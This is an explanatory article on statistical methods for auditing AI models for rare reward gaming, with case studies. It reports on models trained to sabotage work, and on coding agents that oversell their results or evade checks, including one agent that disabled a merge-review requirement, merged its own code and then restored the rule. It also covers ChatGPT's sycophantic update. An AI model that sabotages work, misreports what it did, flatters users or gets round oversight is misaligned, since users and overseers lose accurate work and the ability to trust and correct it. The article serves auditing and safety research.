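AuditBench measures how often an investigator includes the right answer among ten guesses, with no penalty for the wrong ones. A real auditor has to follow up all ten. An experiment must include sound models to measure how often auditors wrongly accuse them.

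In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work for Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to sort the five models. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

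Petri's summary reports and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but those few transcripts had little effect on averages taken over thousands, many of which were mildly odd for unrelated reasons. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An auditor of a released model can do the same, which is useful because rare gaming may barely change an average. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and some of their actions, such as deleting files, would look suspicious to anyone. Gaming that resembles honest error would be harder to find this way.

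Auditors in such games also know that something may be planted, which gives them a reason to keep looking. In a real audit, finding nothing might mean that there is nothing to find. Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors fail to find a hidden goal, that provides "some assurance". The amount depends on sensitivity. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of containing a fault, and an audit catches a fault with probability $s$ and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of a fault is

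$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

If $p = 10\%$, a clean audit with AuditBench's best tool, which has a sensitivity of 58%, would lower the probability to about 4.5%. A clean result from a single agent run in Anthropic's game, with a sensitivity of 13%, would lower it only to 8.8%. Neither sensitivity was measured on a released model, so these figures illustrate how much a clean audit might reassure us and are not estimates for any real system.

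### Dating the start of gaming

An audit can also find gaming but misjudge when it began. Wang and colleagues tested this in CHERRL, their testbed, where they rewarded one planted feature through an LLM judge. The model learned to game the reward in six of eight runs. To set a reference start date, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds for their two warning signals, used the most common date, and reported the earliest and latest dates as a range.

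They then built an auditing agent that can read the prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy scores from each training step, but not the clean reward or the planted feature. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simple monitor that examines 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time. The numbers below are training steps.

| Task and planted feature | Reference date (range) | Auditing agent | Claude Code with Opus | Simple monitor |
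|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | missed |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | missed |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |

The auditing agent's date fell inside the range in four runs and was five or six steps early in the other two. Wang and colleagues call its successful search pattern "bracket-and-shrink". The agent samples outputs from early, middle and late in training and looks for a feature that has become more common. It counts that feature at steps in between to narrow down where the rise occurred, then checks the steps around the rise closely. In one health run, it noticed that answers increasingly ended with a "feel free"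 invitation and traced the start to step 91, exactly the reference date. A friendly closing line looks normal in any single answer and stands out only as it becomes more common, but the simple monitor did not compare outputs over time.

During development, an agent running on a different model looked mainly at the first and last steps. It correctly reported gaming but dated the start to step 631, the last one, instead of the reference date of step 116. Comparing the two ends of a record can show that the behaviour changed, but not when. The last step is an easy wrong choice because the behaviour is most obvious there. With that date, 515 steps of gamed training would have been treated as clean.

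All six runs in the test contained gaming, so it does not measure the rate of false alarms. The planted features leave visible traces in the text, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the search would work on subtler gaming. A second version of the agent dated the self-praise in the health run to within one step, but wrongly labelled it a formatting trick.

Auditors of a released model can use the dated versions that its developer keeps available in place of training steps. Suppose a company releases a version every two months from January to September, and gaming begins with the March version. An auditor who compares only the January and September versions will find the gaming but may blame the September update. The developer would then investigate the wrong training change, and people who used the versions from March to July would get no warning. Running the same prompts on the May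 version, and then on the March one, would show that the gaming began in March.

This works only while the old versions still run. It is also messier than searching through one training run, because developers may change the data, the reward and the model's instructions between releases. Gaming can disappear in one version and return in another, so an auditor who skips versions may miss an earlier episode.

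## How many outputs must be audited to find rare gaming

The researcher who picked the saboteurs out of five Claude models had about 2,100 transcripts, a few of which plainly showed the sabotage. An auditor of a released model may have no such transcript. If a model games its reward in one output out of a thousand, an auditor who reads 500 outputs has a 61% chance of seeing no gaming. Two audits published in 2026 report real rates that can be used to calculate how many outputs are enough.

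### Two audits of agent transcripts

In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies how AI systems behave, published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers about 8,600 real coding sessions. A little under 5,000 came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce staff's own work with coding agents.

The audit looked for *overselling*, where the agent leads the user to think the work is more complete or better checked than the transcript supports, and *monitor evasion*, where the agent weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission. In one session, the agent switched off the requirement for an approving review before any merge to the project's main branch, merged its own code and switched the requirement back on. A reward for apparent success could encourage both behaviours, but a transcript doesn't show what the model was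 rewarded for, so the audit measures conduct that resembles reward gaming without establishing its cause.

Claude Fable drafted a detailed rubric for each behaviour, and Transluce's researchers revised it by hand. Claude Opus 5 then judged each transcript, recording whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was close, and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be blatant or have serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production. The researchers tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read the cases flagged as severe, and compared the results with a small set they had labelled themselves. Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol argued against every severe verdict and could overturn it, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements.

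| | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce's own sessions, all cases | Transluce's own sessions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% of 4,990 | 1.9% | 0.7% of 3,671 | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% of 4,788 | 1.8% | 5.7% of 3,627 | 0.1% |

The rate depends heavily on how severe a case must be to count. In SWE-chat, counting every case of overselling gives a rate 19 times as high as counting only the severe ones. The two sets of sessions also differ a great deal, which is a reason not to quote the rate from either as the rate for coding agents in general.

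A much lower figure comes from the training of Occamy-1.0, a 35-billion-parameter model that carries out long office tasks with files and software tools. The Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) reports four confirmed cases of reward hacking in 4,352 runs, or 0.09%. Automatic detectors first screened the runs for signs such as a high reward after very little work. Reviewers then read each run in the context of its task and gave every suspicious run an independent second review. For high-risk cases, they also checked the raw record of tool calls. The team confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the grading, and it left cases with missing evidence open.

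Four is therefore a minimum. All four cases also came from repeated attempts at the same task.

Both audits mainly rechecked outputs that the first check had flagged. This removes false alarms but can't find cases the first check missed, so the sensitivity of both audits remains uncertain.

### What an audit that finds nothing rules out

Suppose a model games its reward in a share $p$ of its outputs, and an auditor with a perfect check examines $n$ outputs chosen at random. Each output is clean with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the sample size that offers a 95% chance of seeing at least one case:

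$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

By the same equation, an auditor who finds no gaming in $n$ outputs can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the check catches only a share $s$ of gamed outputs, the auditor needs about $3/(sp)$ outputs instead of $3/p$.

| True rate of gaming | Outputs needed, perfect check | Outputs needed, check that catches half |
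|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.003% | 100,000 | 200,000 |

A rate of 0.003% is not negligible in a widely used product. At a million outputs a day it means 30 gamed outputs daily.

Published results often report a rate of zero without an upper limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an earlier study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.11%. The paper also cites the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer. Readers can calculate an upper limit from such a figure only if they know the number of samples and whether 0.0% is exactly zero. For example, Transluce's 0.0% for severe evasion in its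 own 3,671 sessions could mean no cases or one, since one case would be 0.03%, which rounds down to 0.0%. The upper limit would be 0.08% with no cases and 0.13% with one.

### Telling two rates apart

Developers also want to know whether a change to a model made gaming rarer, and that takes far more data than finding a single case. The usual standard asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of announcing a difference that isn't there. For two groups of equal size, the number of outputs needed in each is approximately

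$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the formula gives about 23,500 outputs per group, and an auditor would expect around 24 gamed outputs in one group and 47 in the other. With rates of 1% and 2%, it gives only about 2,300 per group. If the check catches half the cases in both groups, the auditor is in effect comparing 0.05% with 0.1% and needs about 47,000 outputs per group.

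Reichherzer and colleagues ran into this problem on a small coding task. They had trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and wanted to know whether the training had made unsafe comparisons rarer. Samples of 2,000 attempts per model typically contained no failures before or after the training. They eventually showed the improvement with a few hundred thousand attempts.

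Transluce hopes that audits like its own can track whether misbehaviour is becoming more or less common. With about 5,000 sessions in each period, severe evasion would have to rise from 1.9% to about 2.7% for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Comparisons between models in the same data are even weaker, and Transluce calls them unreliable. The judge flagged overselling in 34.5% of 3,741 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.4% of 46 sessions with Claude Opus 4.7, but the interval around the second figure runs from about 9% to 31%. More sessions would narrow that interval, but the comparison would still be unfair because users chose the models for different tasks.

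It helps to choose the lowest rate worth detecting before looking at the data, as OpenAI did when it registered a detection threshold for a forecast of misbehaviour. Otherwise an auditor can choose whatever rate the sample happened to be large enough to detect.

### Four cases that count as one

All of these formulas assume that the outputs are independent, so that finding gaming in one doesn't change the probability of finding it in the next. The four Occamy cases violate this assumption because they are attempts at the same task, which had a loophole, and a model that found the loophole in one attempt was likely to find it in others.

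If the four cases were independent, the standard error of the count would be about the square root of 4, or 2. When cases come in clusters, the squares of the cluster sizes are added up before taking the root. Here there is one cluster of four:

$$\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2 \qquad\text{against}\qquad \sqrt{4^2} = 4$$

Doubling the standard error has the same effect as cutting the number of independent runs to a quarter, so the audit gives about as much information as one case in 1,088 independent runs. If the four cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval, the range of rates compatible with the count, would run from 0.025% to 0.24%. Counting them as one case in 1,088 widens it to about 0.002% to 0.5%.

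Clustering also affects how to divide an audit between tasks and repeated attempts. Suppose one task in 200 has a loophole and the model exploits it in a quarter of its attempts. Auditing 16 attempts at each of 272 tasks, or 4,352 runs, gives a 74% chance of finding at least one case. Auditing one attempt at each of 4,352 different tasks raises that chance above 99%. Repeated attempts measure how often a model exploits a known loophole, but estimating how common loopholes are requires more tasks.

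The same point limits what the Accio Team can conclude. The team suggests that reward hacking at this model's scale comes mostly from defects in tasks and grading, not from deliberate deception. One defective task fits that explanation but is weak evidence for "mostly". The 0.09% figure also doesn't carry over to released models. A developer can repair a faulty training task, and the team describes several repairs, such as adding the grading files only after the agent has finished. But users keep bringing new tasks that nobody has checked for loopholes.

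Real sessions cluster by user. One person accounts for 41 of the severe evasion cases in the SWE-chat data, almost half. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions had explicit rules about code review, which gave the agent more rules to break. If sessions were independent, the interval around the 1.9% rate would be 1.5% to 2.3%. Allowing for this one user makes the standard error about four times as large and widens the interval to roughly 0.3% to 3.5%, assuming the user contributed only a small share of the sessions. Without the 41 cases, the rate would fall to about 1.1%.

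Both figures are valid. The higher one describes the sessions in the dataset, and the lower one may be closer to what a typical user would see. A user with no review rules would see no evasion, because there are no rules to evade. An auditor can report the share of users affected as well as the share of sessions, and can cap the number of sessions taken from any one user.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

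At these sample sizes, language models review most of the outputs, and when gaming is rare most of their flags can be wrong, as in the earlier imaginary audit of 1,000 outputs. If a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% reads 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are gamed, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 198. It flags 2.78% of the outputs, and only 29% of those flags are correct.

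If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, simple algebra can recover the true rate from the flag rate. The flag rate $f$ combines correct flags and false alarms:

$$f = p \cdot Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Here $Se$ is sensitivity and $Sp$ is specificity. Solving for the true rate $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

$$p = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.0278 + 0.98 - 1}{0.80 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.0078}{0.78} = 1\%$$

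The correction recovers the right answer only because the example supplied the exact error rates. If the judge's specificity were really 99%, the same flags would imply a true rate of 2.3%. If it were 97%, the formula would return −0.3%, which is impossible and means that false alarms alone could explain all the flags. A real auditor has to estimate specificity from outputs that experts have confirmed to be clean. Two false alarms in 100 such outputs suggest a specificity of 98%, but are consistent with anything from about 93% to 99.8%. Estimating specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 clean outputs, and even then the corrected rate could be anywhere between about 0.4% and 1.6%.

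False alarms also greatly increase the number of outputs needed to compare two groups. With this judge, telling a gaming rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 535,000 outputs per group, 23 times as many as with a perfect check. It takes so many because the judge flags about 2.1% of outputs in one group and 2.2% in the other, and nearly all of those flags are false.

Transluce published no sensitivity or specificity for its judge, so nobody can apply the correction to its rates. Its own sessions offer a partial check, because a judge can't raise more false alarms than flags. After the second model's review, the judge flagged at most one severe evasion in 3,671 of those sessions. False alarms at that rate would explain very little of the 1.9% in SWE-chat. This argument is weaker if the SWE-chat sessions were harder to judge, and they probably were, since a session with no review rules is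 easy to clear. For overselling of any degree, the same reasoning caps the false alarm rate in Transluce's own sessions at about 6%, well below the 34.7% flagged in SWE-chat.

The number of missed cases is harder to bound. Under the severity rule, the judge must rate doubtful cases as not severe. Transluce also found that lies of omission were difficult to detect, because the judge has to search the whole transcript for something the agent never did. In Transluce's comparison of models, the judge comes from the same developer as the agents, and judges may share errors with the models they grade.

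### Where to send the experts

Experts can read only a small share of the outputs, so a classifier can choose most of what they read. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are gamed, a rate of 0.1%, and the classifier has the same error rates as the judge above. It flags 2,078 outputs. Experts who read all of them find 80 gamed outputs, compared with about two in a random sample of the same size.

The other 20 gamed outputs are among the 97,922 that the classifier cleared. To estimate how many it missed, the experts also read a random sample of 2,000 cleared outputs. The sample covers about one cleared output in 49, so each gamed output they find in it adds about 49 to the estimate. Finding one would bring the estimate to 80 + 49 = 129 gamed outputs, or 0.13%.

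But about two times in three, this sample will contain none of the 20. By the rule of three, up to 0.15% of the cleared group, or 147 outputs, could then be gamed, and the audit can only place the overall rate between 0.08% and 0.23%. Reading 4,078 outputs chosen at random would turn up about four cases and give an interval from 0.03% to 0.25%. Two-stage sampling therefore provides many more examples to study and raises the lower limit substantially, but it barely improves the upper limit. To lower that, the experts have to read more of the outputs that look clean.

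Prediction-powered inference uses a judge in another way. The judge labels a very large set of outputs, and experts label a small random sample that the judge has also labelled. The estimate is the judge's flag rate plus the average difference between the experts' labels and the judge's:

$$\hat{p} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{judge, all outputs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)}_{\text{experts' correction}}$$

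Here $f$ is 1 when the judge flags an output and $y$ is 1 when the experts call it gamed. The estimate doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It is correct on average however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the experts are right and their sample is random.

When gaming is rare, a mediocre judge can still make the estimate worse, and whether the method is worth using depends largely on the judge's false alarm rate. In the 1% example, with 100,000 outputs labelled by the judge and 2,000 by experts, the experts' labels alone would give a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. Adding the judge in the way just described raises it to 0.33, because the judge's many false alarms create more variation than its correct flags remove. Giving the judge's labels less weight, about 0.28 here, lowers the error only to 0.20. A judge with a specificity of 99.9% would lower it to 0.13,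 about the same as using three times as many expert labels without a judge.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

When a behaviour is rare, almost none of the outputs in an audit show it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour in a single response to that prompt. A prompt that has not yet produced the behaviour may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, which repeated sampling can reveal.

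Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and these tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Jones and colleagues turn each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. If $S$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, then among the highest scores the logarithm of $S$ falls along a roughly straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

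The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extends it to rarer prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1% have a probability of at least $10^{-4}$ and the worst 0.1% at least $10^{-3}$. As the prompts became ten times rarer, the size of the exponent shrank from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. On a straight line it shrinks by the same factor at every tenfold step, to 2.25 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7 for the worst in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore a probability of about 2%, although the highest in the test was around 0.1%.

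Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test prompts. Low forecasts are the more serious error because they lead a developer to think the model is safer than it is.

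For an audit of gaming, the method's main weakness is that it assumes the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. A developer can meet this assumption for a while by sampling real traffic, but users' habits change. The forecast also depends on only ten prompts, so one odd test set can shift it. The method also mainly targets the worst prompt rather than prevalence. A model can have one prompt that almost always triggers gaming and still game very few outputs overall.

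### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling makes the behaviour common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. The auditor draws outputs from an altered model that misbehaves often, and weights each output by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

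$h(x_i)$ is 1 if output $x_i$ shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Suppose there is only one bad answer, which the original model gives once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives half the time. In 500 attempts the altered model gives it about 250 times, and each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the original rate. Sampling the original model directly would take about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once.

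Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the altered model by steering. They measure how a model's internal activity differs between safe and unsafe examples, then add that difference to its activity while it writes. Too much steering produces text that the original model would never write, and a few outputs with huge weights then dominate the estimate. To limit this, they blend the steered model with the original and can switch to the original after the first few words. On harmful requests, and on tests for flattery and invented facts, their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

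Testing each request only once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once in its most likely way. After 10,000 attempts per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

Rewording a request can shift the rate by several orders of magnitude. One neutral paraphrase raised the rate for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from about one in a million to 19%. Even an accurate estimate for a fixed list of prompts can therefore be far from the rate in real use. Angell and colleagues say a realistic model of ordinary users' prompts would be an extremely valuable next step.

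The method needs the model's weights and relies on an LLM judge that can make mistakes. So far it has covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length, not coding agents, whose gaming unfolds over many steps.

A more basic problem arises when the altered model misbehaves in different ways from the original. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, describes an extreme form of this problem for a search over inputs, where importance sampling will probably return no positive estimate if the inputs that trigger the behaviour are hard to find. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also points out that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability.

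Reichherzer and colleagues measured how far off the estimates can be for models trained to avoid a particular failure. Training changes the probability of each next word, and reversing that change, past the point where the training began, makes the failure common again. The team labeled one batch of 1,024 outputs at a point where the failure was common, and used it to estimate the trained model's failure rate in two ways. The first is importance sampling. The second assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line along the path back to the trained model, and calculates the slope from the probabilities of the failures in the batch.

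In the secret-token example, 124 of the 1,024 outputs (12%) failed at a point 5.5 units from the trained model. If the natural log of the failure rate fell by 1.5 for each unit closer to the trained model, the trained model's failure rate would be $0.12 \times e^{-1.5 \times 5.5}$, or about 0.003%.

The straight-line method came within a factor of three of the directly counted rate for 37 of the 41 combinations of model and task tested. Importance sampling was accurate on short expressions, where a failure takes a single form, but was sometimes very inaccurate on whole functions, which can fail in several ways. The table shows four of the function tasks. The last three columns give each estimate divided by the directly counted rate, so 1 is perfect.

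| Rate from direct counting | Share of failures whose code the altered model also wrote | Importance sampling, same batch | Importance sampling, batch chosen using labels | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 0.013 | 0.016 | 1.31 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 11 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.12 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 1.32 | 1.55 | 5.03 |

On the task in the top row, both importance sampling estimates were at least 60 times too low. The altered model failed often, but its batch contained none of the programs that made up the original model's failures, so there was nothing relevant to reweight. The 95% interval around the worse estimate ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate, and an auditor who saw such a narrow interval would have had no reason to doubt it. On the second task, a rare failure appeared once with a large weight and made the estimate 11 times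 too high.

An auditor could spot the problem from the second column, but computing it requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace. Comparing the two estimates from the same batch is only a partial check. They differ by a factor of 100 in the top row, but on the third task both are at least eight times too low. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only one small model on short pieces of code, and they note that steering of the kind Angell and colleagues use might reproduce more of the original failures.

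Reward gaming in code resembles the whole functions more than the short expressions. An agent can hard-code answers, edit the tests, skip a check or read the grader's files, and an altered model that mostly edits tests would be little help in estimating how often the original hard-codes answers. These methods also need access to the model's internals or to an earlier version of it. An outside auditor of a closed model seldom has either, so must rely on random samples, LLM judges and expert reading, at the sample sizes worked out above.

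## Two ChatGPT changes whose reward was found at fault after release

Unlike outside auditors, OpenAI has ChatGPT's training data and reward scores, and it can search users' conversations for a single word. It has twice explained publicly how a reward made ChatGPT's answers worse. An update in April 2025 made the chatbot flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. From November 2025, newer models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, and OpenAI took about five months to publish the reason.

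### The update that flattered its users

In spring 2025 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched a year earlier and updated several times since. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company builds these updates. Engineers train a base model to imitate good example answers, then apply reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These include scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them into a single candidate.

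The April candidate combined changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

OpenAI's checks before release included offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. In-house testers also chatted with the model and reported their impressions. In A/B tests, a small group of users got the new version, and the company compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

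| Signal | When (2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Before 24 April | Generally good, but none measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear |
| A/B test | Before 24 April | Users seemed to like the new version |
| In-house testers | Before 24 April | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Public reaction | 25–27 April | Users complained of absurd flattery |
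| OpenAI's monitoring of early use | 25–27 April | By Sunday 27 April the fault was clear |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but the ones that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI released the change because the A/B test looked good, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to be proud of someone for coming off their medication. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

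OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on the night of 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The company blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said its early assessment was that the changes had looked beneficial individually but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs signal probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

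The most detailed outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version that staff called HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

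The two accounts differ on what warnings OpenAI had before the release. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy before the release. Both accounts can be true if the discussion happened outside the formal tests. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a much more specific warning than "slightly off".

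### Why users' ratings could not check the reward

A simplified reward shows how changes that look harmless separately can together encourage flattery. Let $h$ be how helpful an answer is and $f$ how much it flatters. Suppose the main signal penalises flattery and scores the answer $h - f$, while users enjoy flattery and their thumbs score it $h + f$. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the reward is

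$$R = (1-w)(h-f) + w(h+f) = h + (2w-1)f$$

Training discourages flattery as long as $w$ is below one half. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.30 and three changes each add 0.08. With any one of them, $w$ is 0.38 and each unit of flattery still lowers the reward by 0.24. With all three, $w$ is 0.54 and each unit raises it by 0.08. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would have found that training still discouraged flattery. The real update combined more signals, and OpenAI has not published their weights.

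In this simplified case the A/B test measures something close to $h + f$, since OpenAI's test counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users prefer, and usage. A model that flatters more but is no more helpful will win the test. Testing more users would only measure the same preference more precisely.

OpenAI used users' approval as part of the reward, to choose HH from the last few candidates, and as the deciding factor in the launch. Choosing HH this way added to the optimisation for users' approval. It resembles the best-of-$n$ sampling that Gao and colleagues studied, but with whole models instead of single responses.

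Return visits did not provide a separate check. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users come back to ChatGPT as a sign that it is useful. But people may also come back for the praise. OpenAI's first post promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help only if people tire of flattery, but HH had done better on daily returns.

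Controlled experiments suggest that people can give high ratings to answers that cause this kind of harm. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated people made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. The raters whose approval trains a model can make the same mistake, and the problem applies to human ratings generally.

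A repair can also reduce user approval. GPT-5 became the default in August 2025 and was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

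The person who presses thumbs-up is usually the one the answer flatters, but the public complaints came from strangers who saw screenshots and had no reason to enjoy the compliment. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, and readers could easily see that the praise was empty. Public complaints do not show how often a fault occurs, but here OpenAI needed only to learn that it existed.

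Before the release, only the in-house testers had given a judgement that was not part of the reward. They were right about HH. How much weight their warning deserved also depends on how often they had objected to updates that turned out fine, which OpenAI does not report. OpenAI has since said it will let qualitative concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good, and it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

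### Counting goblins

A new test for sycophancy could not detect a fault that nobody had thought of. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming.

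GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often. In the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported three mentions in four messages and estimated that the word appeared in more than half of their conversations. Others suggested that the model had found a compact metaphor for messy systems, or that OpenAI had planted the word as a watermark. Nobody in the thread guessed the cause that OpenAI later gave.

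OpenAI first looked at where the words occurred. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" came with a system prompt asking for playful, unpretentious enthusiasm. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT's traffic:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

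This linked the goblins to the personality but not yet to the reward. The system prompt alone could have produced them, or people who chose Nerdy may have talked more about fantasy games.

With help from Codex, researchers then compared the reward scores of reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of outputs on the same task that did not. Comparing within a task rules out the possibility that some topics attract both creatures and high scores. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

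OpenAI does not give the number of datasets. The smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with outputs containing creature words scoring higher in 16. If creature words had no effect on the signal, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 75 attempts. That would be fairly strong evidence against the signal, because the words had already clustered in the Nerdy personality and OpenAI suspected its personality training before running the comparison. It would be weaker if the researchers had searched through many signals, since among 20 that creature words did not affect, at least one would give a result this lopsided almost a quarter of the time.

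The comparison also does not show whether the signal rewarded the word "goblin" itself or the playfulness that probably accompanies it. Researchers could test this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in an answer and scoring it again, but OpenAI does not report having done so. The reward would have strengthened the habit in either case, but the repair would differ. A reward for the word itself needs correcting, while a reward for playfulness may teach the model another verbal habit once the goblins are gone.

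A goblin in one answer may be what the designers wanted, and OpenAI says a single one could be "harmless, even charming". The failure is the repetition, which a reward that scores one answer at a time does not measure. The "feel free" endings in the CHERRL experiments of Wang and colleagues were similar. The goblins are a mild case of reward gaming as defined here, and Rogero lists them as one.

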